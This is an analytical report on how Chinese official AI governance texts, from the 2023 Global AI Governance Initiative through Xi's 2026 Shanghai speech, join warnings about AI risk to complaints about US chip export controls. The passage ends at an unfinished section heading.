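# How China's official statements join AI safety to opposition to US containment

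## What are the two messages, and how did they come to be joined?

Chinese officials regularly deliver two messages about artificial intelligence (AI). They warn that AI carries grave risks for every country and call for international rules to manage those risks. They also condemn US restrictions on the technology China can buy, above all advanced computer chips, as hegemony, containment and suppression. Both messages often appear in the same text. An early example is the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), a set of proposals that President Xi Jinping announced in Beijing on 18 October 2023.

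The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains both messages. Near the top, the ministry wrote that "AI technologies also bring about unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". Further down, it opposed the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to put up barriers and disrupt the global AI supply chain. It named no country, but "unilateral coercive measures" is the usual term in Chinese diplomacy for sanctions and export bans that one state imposes on its own authority, and the American rules on chips fit that description. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, read the Initiative as an attempt to push back against those rules.

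The history of the two messages partly explains why China's official statements warn about AI while also demanding freer access to it.

### What the chip controls restrict

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it text, images or other data and adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. AI chips can do thousands of calculations at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor, and developers link many thousands of these chips for weeks or months to train one leading model. Over the past decade, larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes chips. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them, training for longer, spending more on electricity or finding better methods. A shortage of good chips therefore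 makes a country's AI work slower and more expensive but does not stop it.

Chips are also easier to withhold than the other ingredients. Research papers and software cross borders easily, whereas only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines and design tools from the United States and some of its allies. On 7 October 2022 the US government used that dependence. It added certain high-performance computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its export controls on China, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. *China says US abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022), a Reuters story in Malay Mail, notes that the rules also applied to certain chips made anywhere in the world with US equipment. Foreign suppliers therefore could not simply replace American ones. The term "chip controls" covers these rules and later versions.

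China relied heavily on foreign chips, which left it vulnerable to the US controls. ISDP (2023), a think tank in Stockholm, put China's semiconductor imports in 2022 at $415 billion, more than it spent on crude oil, and estimated that domestic producers met only about a fifth of demand. Those figures cover all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, and advanced AI chips make up a small part of the total. American suppliers also depended on China, which bought 29 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and US officials knew the controls would reduce those suppliers' sales.

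The US government says it imposes such restrictions to protect national security. In March 2023, Ned Price, then the State Department's spokesman, denied that the aim was to hold China back (McDonald 2023, *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’*, Associated Press). Chinese officials reply that security is a pretext for hindering competitors, which they usually call "overstretching" national security.

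### Who speaks for Beijing

A charge from Xi weighs more than the same words from a diplomat, because he is China's top leader and seldom attacks the United States by name in public. When he did so in March 2023, *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) called it an unusual departure, and McDonald found it all the more striking because Xi's public remarks are usually bland.

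An initiative that Xi launches in person ranks close behind, because the ministries then promote it for years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), placed the AI initiative alongside his earlier ones on development, security and civilization. Within ten days, China's Ministry of Commerce (2023) had reposted the English text from the site of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Two years later, when a UN panel on science and technology asked for views on AI, the Chinese government submitted the same text in its *Contribution by China* (2025). White papers from the State Council, China's cabinet, and position papers from the Foreign Ministry also set out settled policy, though the position papers often go to a small audience of diplomats and specialists.

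A spokesperson's remark carries less weight. Spokespeople answer whatever the press asks that day. At the briefing where Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry first responded to the chip controls, she also took questions on Elon Musk's ideas about Taiwan and on wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Her answers don't announce policy, but they are a good guide to the current line, which she and her colleagues repeat in phrases that change slowly.

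State media and scholars can be blunter than officials because their words commit the government to less. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, discussed the Initiative alongside the American chip rules, which Washington had tightened one day earlier. The Foreign Ministry's remarks on the Initiative did not make that connection. Chinese academics such as Shi Yinhong of Renmin University interpret the leadership's thinking for foreign reporters, and their interpretations are informed opinion.

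The Chinese original of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) twice uses the adverb *eyi*, "maliciously", once for those who obstruct other countries' AI development and once for those who cut the AI supply chain. The English version omits the word both times, which makes the complaint milder. This does not establish a fixed policy of softening, since the English version of a 2022 Chinese paper also speaks of "malicious obstruction".

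### Anquan, securitization and hybrid framing

*Anquan* (安全) causes more trouble, because it covers both "safety", meaning freedom from accidents and malfunctions, and "security", meaning protection against enemies. In the Chinese text of the Initiative, the ministry used it for relations between states, order in society, the dependability of AI systems and the protection of data. Translators have to choose an English word each time, and their choices have been inconsistent. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), on AI ethics, uses the phrase "safe, reliable, controllable", while the Initiative a year later uses "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Writing in the state press, the AI researcher Zeng Yi (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, avoided the choice by using "safety and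 security challenges".

The changes in wording look more like the habits of different translators than a change in China's thinking. Huang noticed the switch from "safe" to "secure" and suggested that China might be moving towards more pragmatic policy concerns. But Chinese diplomats had already used "security" in a 2021 paper on military AI, and "safety" returned in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

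Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", an official who demands it in AI may mean that AI must stay under human control, that hostile powers must not use it against China, or that it must not threaten the Party's rule, and he need not specify which. This makes it easier in Chinese than in English to move from the dangers of AI itself to the danger posed by a rival country.

In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization, the act of calling something a security matter. They argued that someone with authority must present an issue to an audience as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state or the nation, and claim that it justifies exceptional measures. The size of the danger is not enough by itself. The attempt succeeds, and the issue leaves ordinary politics, only if the audience agrees. According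 to E-International Relations, a website for students of international relations, the three scholars compared this kind of speech to making a bet or a promise, where saying the words performs the act.

States mostly cast one another as threats. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained that states and similar groups do this easily, while a speaker who names a danger to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Their article examined the levels between these two, and used "macrosecuritization" for framings that reach beyond a single state. Climate change is a common example. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, applied the idea to the Greenland ice sheet, which people have come to see as a threat to coasts across the planet.

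Hybrid framing combines the two levels: a government presents AI as a danger to all humanity while also presenting a rival state or its policy as a danger. Chinese officials who do this want governments to treat AI as a grave matter that calls for joint action, but they also want Washington to stop treating chips as a security matter and return them to ordinary trade, a move that theorists in the field call desecuritization.

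The warning about AI fits the theory only loosely. The ministry wrote in the Initiative that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", which is the kind of language used in a security claim. But it asked for risk-based testing, tiered management, laws and ethics reviews, which are normal regulatory tools, and proposed no emergency measures.

Inside China, security language about AI has served a different purpose. Jinghan Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was securitizing AI, or framing it as a security matter, to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He attributed the appeal of this language to China's long-standing anxieties about its technology and to the needs of regime security. Used this way, security language speeds up a technology's development. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT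 as a security threat*, described a similar mix of concerns after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot in late 2022. Its success made Chinese officials anxious about losing ground to the United States and worried about ideology and regime security, and they responded with rules for generative AI. Domestic policy thus already combined the fear of what AI might do with the fear of going without it, so it is less surprising that diplomats later voiced them together.

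### The warning about AI risk

China's national AI strategy dates from 2017, according to *Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021), an interview for the British think tank Chatham House. Ethical norms meant to carry out the national plan followed in 2021, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*. Like the strategy, the norms were guidance for people in China. They contain six basic requirements, one of which is that AI be controllable and trustworthy, and eighteen specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply or use it.

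In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned other countries of "serious harms or even disasters" for mankind from military AI in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry called on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and to avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. It said human control means that people must be able to suspend a weapon system at any time. The paper was not binding on China or anyone else, and China had obvious reasons to ask for restraint from the United States, which was ahead of it in military technology.

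Eleven months later the Chinese government widened the subject to AI in general with its paper on ethics. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted it in Geneva on 16 November 2022 at a meeting of the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2022). The Chinese government asked states to keep worst-case scenarios in mind, build early warning mechanisms and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also wanted developers to make their systems explainable and traceable. Huang found the passages on algorithmic fairness indistinguishable from what an American organization might write.

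### The complaint about containment

Chinese complaints about technology restrictions are older than the chip controls. The United States had earlier put Huawei, China's best-known technology company, on a blacklist that cut its access to processor chips and crippled its smartphone business. The October 2022 rules went far beyond one company. The day after their release, an AFP reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for a response. She accused Washington of "wantonly" blocking Chinese firms and abusing export controls "to maintain its sci-tech hegemony", and predicted that the move would backfire (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). Her arguments were about fair competition, trade rules, American companies' own losses and global supply chains, and she did not mention the dangers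 of AI. Six days later she also accused the United States of overstretching national security (China Daily, *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices*, 2022).

In February 2023 the government gave the complaint a history in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), a long report on American dominance in politics, the military, the economy, finance, technology and culture. Science and Technology Daily (2023) dates its release to 20 February, and China Daily reprinted it. The technology chapter first accuses the United States of monopolizing intellectual property at the expense of poorer countries, then turns to Japan. It says American pressure on Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s cut their share of the world market from 50 percent to 10, while American firms gained. It leaves out other causes, such as the rise of South Korean producers, but the example still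 conveys the intended lesson that Washington does this to any country that catches up, including allies. The chapter then covers Huawei, the more than 1,000 Chinese enterprises on sanction lists, and American lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan over exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that the United States controls.

The chapter doesn't mention another text on the subject from the same week, the Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). Point 15 in its list of twenty promises to work with other countries to prevent the security risks of AI. That point cites the two position papers and contains no complaint about technology restrictions. So as late as February 2023, the government could keep the two messages in separate documents.

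On 6 March 2023, Xi told political advisers from the private business sector why the previous five years had been so hard. He said Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round containment, encirclement and suppression (*ezhi*, *weidu* and *daya*). He mentioned neither AI nor chips in that sentence, though later in the speech he urged capable private firms to do more for China's self-reliance in science and technology. The accusation appears in the official Chinese summary of the meeting, which China Daily printed as *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), but not in the shorter English version on the same page. The omission may be ordinary trimming, and foreign correspondents had translated the remark within hours.

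Shi Yinhong told McDonald that Xi and his foreign minister, who spoke a day later of possible "conflict and confrontation", had put things dramatically but that the substance was China's long-term stance. That seems right about the substance, but Xi was now making the accusation himself, so officials who accused Washington of suppression after March 2023 were repeating their leader.

### From the small print to the leader's speech

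China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already joined the two messages in the last paragraph of its 2021 paper on military AI. After noting that the technology has both civilian and military uses, the ministry called for stronger regulation but said countries should also oppose "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and remove man-made barriers in science and technology. The paper came out ten months before the chip controls of October 2022, so the pairing cannot have begun as a response to them. It more likely grew out of earlier disputes such as the one over Huawei, and the chip controls then gave China much more to object to. The dual-use point also shows how the ministry connected the two messages. If the same technology can guide a missile and read an X-ray, a government worried about missiles may cut off access for medical use too, and Chinese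 diplomats wanted to rule that out in advance.

The ethics paper of November 2022, published six weeks after the controls, has a similar clause against "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. This clause also comes near the end, in the part on international cooperation, where few non-specialists would have seen it.

During 2023 the pairing moved to more prominent forums. In July China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that each country should regulate AI according to its own social characteristics, then accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Huang took this as a reference to the semiconductor controls. The charge was harsher than those in the position papers, and Zhang made it in front of the government it was aimed at.

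In September 2023, China's State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office, published *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper that raises both subjects in a survey of the world's problems. Under the heading "development deficit", it criticizes countries that take a "small yard, high fence" approach, the Biden administration's phrase for tight restrictions on a few sensitive technologies. A few lines later, under "governance deficit", it notes that AI lacks sound governance, but it does not connect the two points.

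Xi's announcement on 18 October 2023 gave the combined message backing at the highest level. Most of the Initiative's objections came from earlier documents. "Ideological lines" comes from the 2021 paper and "exclusive groups" from the 2022 paper, while "monopoly" was a theme of the February report on hegemony. The Initiative added a reference to the AI supply chain, which export controls on chips interrupt. Because the phrases were old, Beijing probably did not write the passage in answer to the American rules of the day before, although the Global Times implied a connection by setting the two side by side. The Commerce Ministry responded to those rules itself on 18 October, in a statement condemning "unilateral bullying". The British government's AI Safety Summit, then two weeks away, better explains the timing. Governments were to discuss the risks of the most advanced models there, and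 China would now arrive with its own text.

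## What do the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 texts say?

The Initiative is short, with three opening paragraphs and eleven proposals, most of them only a few sentences long. Within a week of Xi's announcement, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked the UN to circulate it under five items of the General Assembly's agenda (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Two of those items concern economic development, and the other three concern information security, biological weapons and the criminal use of computers. Beijing was thus presenting the Initiative as being about dangers as well as growth.

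### Risks and remedies in the Initiative

After its general warning about unpredictable risks, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned specific dangers in several of the proposals. States could use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs. Terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs could misuse it. Armed forces could adopt it too hastily, so the ministry asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent. It also mentioned the theft of personal data and bias over ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender.

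The ministry only briefly addressed the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. It asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but didn't describe how control might fail or what to do if it did.

The ministry's main proposed remedy is a system of tests based on levels of risk. For example, a program that recommends films would face lighter rules than one that helps to run a power station. "Tiered and category-based management" means sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and by what they do. "Agile governance" means changing the rules quickly as the technology changes. Developers would make their systems easier to explain and predict, and let others review, monitor and trace them. Governments would add privacy laws and ethics reviews.

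These proposals are sensible, but so vague that a government could endorse every remedy in the Initiative without changing anything it does. The ministry did not specify who would set the risk levels, who would run the tests or what would happen to a system that failed, and it set no deadlines. It supported UN discussions about creating a body to govern AI, but that does not commit anyone to creating one.

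The Chinese text is a little clearer than the English about who is to blame for the dangers. In the English version of the proposal on sovereignty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "using AI technologies" to manipulate opinion and interfere abroad. In the Chinese version, it opposes using a technological advantage (*jishu youshi*, 技术优势) for those purposes. This limits the accusation to countries that are ahead in AI, as the United States was in 2023. The translators may have dropped "advantage" because it was awkward in English, but they also dropped "maliciously" twice, so the English is milder in at least three places.

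Another difference is probably just poor translation. The English version of the first proposal makes "ensuring social security" a condition of AI development, which sounds like a reference to pensions. The Chinese phrase, *shehui anquan* (社会安全), means the safety of society, which can include public order.

### The clause on equal rights

The complaint about technology restrictions comes in the fourth proposal. The ministry began by claiming that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It included "social system" to cover China's one-party rule and to rule out in advance the argument that some countries should have less access to AI because they are not democracies. It then called on countries to share knowledge about AI and to release the technology as open source, so that anyone can download, use and modify it. It ended by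 objecting to ideological lines, exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures.

This order turns a trade grievance into a complaint about a violated right. Under American export rules, a company needs a licence to sell a restricted chip to China, and the US government may refuse it. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, a refusal deprives China of something it is owed. The ministry cited no treaty as the source of this right.

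The Initiative also attached no conditions to the right to develop AI. A country does not have to pass a test or accept inspection before claiming that right. The proposal on risk-based testing comes straight after the one on equal rights, but the text does not connect them. The ministry put the warning and the complaint next to each other without explaining how they are related, so the pairing is looser than it first appears.

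### The Action Plan's principles and thirteen actions

The Action Plan of July 2025 is about twice as long as the Initiative and much more practical. Its opening paragraph has a similar warning, but calls the risks "unprecedented" instead of "unpredictable". The English version describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese version says only that AI *can* also be such a public good (*ye keyi shi*, 也可以是), which leaves open the possibility that it won't be. This report takes the Chinese text from the news site Huanqiu and treats it as the text of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

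The 2025 Action Plan lists six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, treats development as the central principle. In *A new paradigm*, Liu (2025) describes the plan as a shift from governing the technology to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. The plan's thirteen actions support his reading.

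The first four actions in the 2025 Action Plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English, are about spreading AI. They call for wider adoption, bold experimentation and the use of AI in fields from manufacturing to poverty relief, as well as more clean power, data centres and computing capacity, especially for the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The fifth action promotes cross-border open-source communities, and the sixth promotes high-quality data and privacy protection. The seventh deals with AI's use of energy and water. The eighth asks international standards bodies to agree on technical rules, and the ninth asks public services such as hospitals and schools to adopt AI first and to assess its safety regularly.

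The Action Plan's tenth action is safety governance. The eleventh commits the signatories of earlier UN agreements to carry them out and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The twelfth is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the thirteenth encourages companies and research institutes from different countries to talk to one another.

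The 2025 Action Plan almost entirely drops the complaint about restrictions. Its Chinese text does not contain the words for monopoly (*longduan*, 垄断), coercion (*qiangzhi*, 强制) or supply chain (*gongyinglian*, 供应链), and it does not mention exclusive groups, ideological lines or the equal right to develop AI. The verb "oppose" appears four times in the 2023 Initiative but not at all in the Action Plan.

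Only a phrase in the Action Plan's second action remains, about the need to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The Initiative referred to barriers created through monopolies and coercive measures. The Action Plan gives no cause for them, so the phrase could apply equally to export bans, incompatible software or a shortage of engineers.

Two smaller details support the same conclusion. The Action Plan mentions only one kind of chip, "low-power chips", which it recommends in the action on energy and the environment. The fifth action calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, which implies that some technology is sensitive and that a government may have good reason to withhold it. American officials defend the chip controls on the same grounds, although they and Chinese officials would disagree about which technology is sensitive.

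### Safety testing and shared risk assessment

On safety, the Action Plan is more detailed than the Initiative in some respects and less in others. Its tenth action repeats the Initiative's proposals for tiered management and a system for testing and evaluating risks. It adds sharing information about threats, emergency response mechanisms and better security for training data. For example, a developer that found criminals bypassing a model's safeguards could warn developers in other countries.

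The Action Plan's most concrete proposal on testing is in its twelfth action, on helping developing countries, which lists "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" among the things that leading AI countries could do. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another country's tests, so companies do not have to repeat them in every market. This would spare poorer countries the cost of building their own laboratories. It would also help Chinese companies sell abroad, because systems that had passed tests in China could enter other markets more easily. For the arrangement to make anyone safer, the countries would first have to agree on what a good test is, which the plan leaves to the standards bodies in its eighth action.

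The plan does not create a joint body to assess risks. The nearest equivalent is the UN scientific panel, which the plan supports but others designed.

| | Initiative (October 2023) | Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Disinformation and interference abroad, terrorism and crime, careless military use, data theft, bias, loss of human control | Misuse and abuse, weak data security, bias, AI's use of energy and water |
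| Who is blamed | Unnamed states that form exclusive groups or use monopolies and coercive measures; terrorists and criminals | Nobody |
| Remedy | Risk-based testing, tiered management, human control, traceable systems, ethics reviews | Risk-based testing, tiered management, threat information, emergency response, mutual recognition of tests |
| Forum | UN discussions about a new institution to govern AI | UN scientific panel and global dialogue, existing standards bodies |
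| Access demands | Equal rights to develop and use AI, open source, no disruption of the supply chain | Fewer technology barriers, open source, shared infrastructure and data, help for the Global South |

The plan dropped the complaint and several of the warnings, including those on terrorism, military AI, disinformation and interference in other countries. The demand that AI always remain under human control became the blander principle of "safety and controllability". Practical cooperation on development took up most of the space. Beijing probably didn't remove the quarrel with Washington to strengthen its case on safety, since the safety passages weakened too.

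### Why the complaint disappeared in 2025

The most likely reason is that the Action Plan was meant to attract partners. The Initiative was Xi's, and the Foreign Ministry published it in China's name. The Action Plan came from the conference in Shanghai, and Liu described it as a joint effort by China and global partners. A government that buys both American chips and Chinese telecoms equipment can support data centres in Africa without offending either country, but it would find it harder to endorse a text that attacks coercive measures.

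China's handling of the plan at the UN supports this reading. According to the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), China's representative sent it to the Secretary-General four days after the conference published it. The plan went out under a single agenda item, on following up the UN's economic and social conferences, whereas the Initiative had gone out under items on information security, biological weapons and crime.

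Timing is a weaker explanation for the plan's cooperative tone. ANSI noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that the plan came a few days after the White House released its own AI plan. A cooperative text contrasted conveniently with the American one. But officials could hardly have drafted and agreed on thirteen actions in three or four days, so they probably settled the tone earlier.

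In his speech opening the same conference, Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). The plan mentions only UN bodies and existing standards organizations. Li also said that China was willing to share its experience and products and would be more open in sharing open-source technology, according to NewsX (2025), an Indian news outlet. He was presenting China as a supplier of AI to countries that lacked it, although Washington has cut China's own supplies.

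Chinese commentators said some of what the drafters had left out. In China Daily, Liu praised the plan as a reflection on a "Western-dominated" system of AI governance, but the plan has no equivalent phrase. He ended by saying that AI cannot be measured by the sophistication of its chips.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi himself attended the conference the following year and repeated the complaint. In *Full text*, the English version that Xinhua released on 17 July, Xi (2026) offered four observations on how countries should handle AI, covering openness, risk, respect for different civilizations and international solidarity. He made the complaint in the observation on risk.

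Xi began that paragraph by asking countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, which seems to mean risks that arise inside the systems and risks that follow from their use. He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and he restored the demand that AI always remain under human control. In the next sentence he said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He also objected to placing one country's security above that of others.

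Here the complaint follows from safety, whereas in the Initiative it followed from an equal right to develop AI. Xi could easily make this move in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In the bilingual version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the word appears five times in that short paragraph. The first two uses concern safe and controllable AI and a "line of security" against abuse, and the last three concern the security of nations.

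The translation also loosens the connection between the two sentences by joining them with "in the meantime", which makes opposing overstretch sound like something to do until AI becomes safe. Xi's word, *tongshi* (同时), means "at the same time", as the translators rendered it later in the speech, and it gives his two demands equal standing.

But his complaint was mild. He mentioned the United States only as the place where young scholars first proposed the concept of AI, at Dartmouth College seventy years earlier. He did not mention chips, export controls, monopolies or supply chains, and he did not use *ezhi* (containment) or *daya* (suppression), words he had used before a Chinese audience in March 2023. In Shanghai he was speaking to foreign governments that he hoped would join his projects.

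Abroad, Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, still took the speech as a jab at American export controls. That is reasonable, because Beijing's standard charge against those controls is that they overstretch national security. But the headline is stronger than the speech. Xi never spoke of a monopoly, and the closest he came was to say that AI development should be a symphony and not a "solo performance by a single country". In China, Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) quoted the sentence on overstretching in full but reduced the advice on risk just before it to a few words about awareness and control.

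Xi also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". With this phrase he invited poorer countries to compare exclusion from AI with their exclusion from earlier industrial revolutions. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, thought that Washington would dismiss such lines but was not their intended audience. Her comment appears in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the conference. Xi backed up the appeal with offers of help. He said that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars, open AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and help thirty countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

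### A stronger warning

The new part of the speech came near the end, when Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research centre in Berlin, wrote in the same forum that this was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. He had raised it in January at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, but in relation to future technologies in general.

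Xi's sentence is stronger in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their safeguards against loss of control. In the English translation, AI is "advancing at a staggering speed" and countries must "constantly refine" the safeguards, but the urgency of the safeguards no longer depends on the speed of AI. Taken literally, the Chinese implies that a country advancing quickly in AI must do more safety work than one advancing slowly, and that would apply to China too.

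It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati pointed out that in Chinese AI policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was not sure that the leadership shares many AI safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theoretical journal published an essay that she read as a sign of a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power. So Xi may have been thinking of systems that escape their operators, of people gradually handing over their decisions to machines, or both.

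Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by where Xi put the warning. She wrote that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI or get only a brief mention. The main texts fit her account fairly well. Testing is the fifth of eleven proposals in the Initiative, and safety governance is the tenth of thirteen actions in the Action Plan, while risk is the second of Xi's four observations. List order is a crude measure of priority, but Chinese officials draft such texts carefully.

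Lu attributes the change to Chinese models having nearly caught up with American ones. She argues that Chinese officials regarded the dangers of the most advanced models as remote when China was far behind, but that a country that wants to lead now has to engage with those dangers. She leaves open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Her explanation also helps make sense of the complaint's timing. Xi criticized American restrictions when Chinese developers had come close to the frontier despite them, so he could keep the complaint to one sentence and sound less like a victim than the ministry had in 2023.

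### The plans of 17 July 2026

On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued their own plan at the conference. The plan is mostly about economic cooperation, which fits the commission's role as the government's economic planning agency. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) listed its eight initiatives in this order: high-quality data, access to computing power, open-source sharing, AI applications across industries, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good.

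In the commission's plan, China promotes access to computing power for other countries, whereas in its complaints about chip controls it is the country that cannot get enough. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) referred to "more inclusive intelligent computing services", and China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) described a plan to build international open-source communities. *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), a summary from the legal database LexisNexis China, also lists support for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, thought the popularity of Chinese open-source models gave Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

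None of these accounts mentions monopolies, coercion or the overstretching of national security. Summaries can omit clauses, so they are weaker evidence than the full text of the Action Plan, but at least one would probably have mentioned a prominent complaint. The plan's purpose may explain why it would leave such complaints out. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) called the plan the to-do list of WAICO, the organization that Li had proposed a year earlier and whose creation Xi had just announced, though the plan does not name WAICO. Countries that join want computing power and training, and may not want to take sides over chips.

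Two other documents from the same conference have similar aims. An ethics plan, issued under the guidance of the industry ministry, calls for countries to manage risks by category and level "in light of their national conditions", as Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reported. The Cyberspace Administration's initiative on AI agents has a section on respecting different models of governance, according to Costigan. Both leave each government free to regulate AI as it likes. Beijing made the same point with the Initiative's reference to "social system", but in these documents it could do so without accusing anyone.

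### Where the complaint appears

The complaint appears in different types of text. Before 2025, Beijing regularly put it in documents: the position papers on military AI and ethics, the Initiative, and the report on American hegemony, which named the United States throughout. In 2025, the main document on AI governance no longer included it. In 2026, the leader's speech included it but, judging by the summaries, the plan issued the same day did not.

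The purpose of a statement is a better guide to how strongly Beijing complains in it about US containment. When Beijing asks other countries to join a project, it leaves the complaint out or reduces it to a phrase about barriers. When Xi or the Foreign Ministry sets out China's principles, the complaint appears in general terms, with no country named. Beijing uses its harshest words to respond to particular American moves, as when Mao Ning and later the Commerce Ministry reacted to the chip rules of 2022 and 2023.

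The Initiative fits this pattern least well. Beijing wanted as many governments as possible to support it, yet still gave the complaint a prominent place. Beijing may have learned from that experience when it wrote the Action Plan, or a list of practical projects may have left less room for grievances. The Action Plan did not replace the Initiative, which the Chinese government was still submitting to a UN panel almost four months later.

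## Does the argument that links AI safety to chip access hold together?

None of the main Chinese documents explains why AI would be safer if China could buy more chips. The Initiative put the warning and the complaint next to each other, and Xi linked them in 2026 mostly through the double meaning of *anquan*. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who no longer speaks for the government, made a fuller argument at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

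In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu wrote that people in China mostly worry about AI safety on two levels: the applications already in use in finance, healthcare and city management, and the technology's future risks. She added a third level, "geopolitical interference", and said American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She also repeated what she had told Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in Beijing in 2019, that if countries stay at odds and use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

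Combined with the official texts, her speech gives an argument in four steps:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
2. Managing those risks takes every state that can build advanced AI.
3. Excluding one of those states destroys trust and fuels a race.
4. Unilateral chip controls exclude China, so they make AI less safe.

Fu never mentioned chips, so the conclusion is an inference, though an easy one for her audience to draw.

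### Which risks cross borders

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), published in the Chinese state press, the American technology policy analyst Daniel Castro argued that only some AI risks cross borders. A self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen does its damage there, and each country can deal with biased algorithms, privacy and deepfakes in its own politics. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere.

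Much of the Initiative is about domestic risks, such as bias and the theft of personal data, and so is part of what worries Beijing most. In September 2026 China's minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). China doesn't need Washington's help to protect its regime and would hardly want it. The argument therefore supports cooperation on a few dangerous capabilities and on loss of control, which is much less than AI governance as a whole.

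### Does safety require China?

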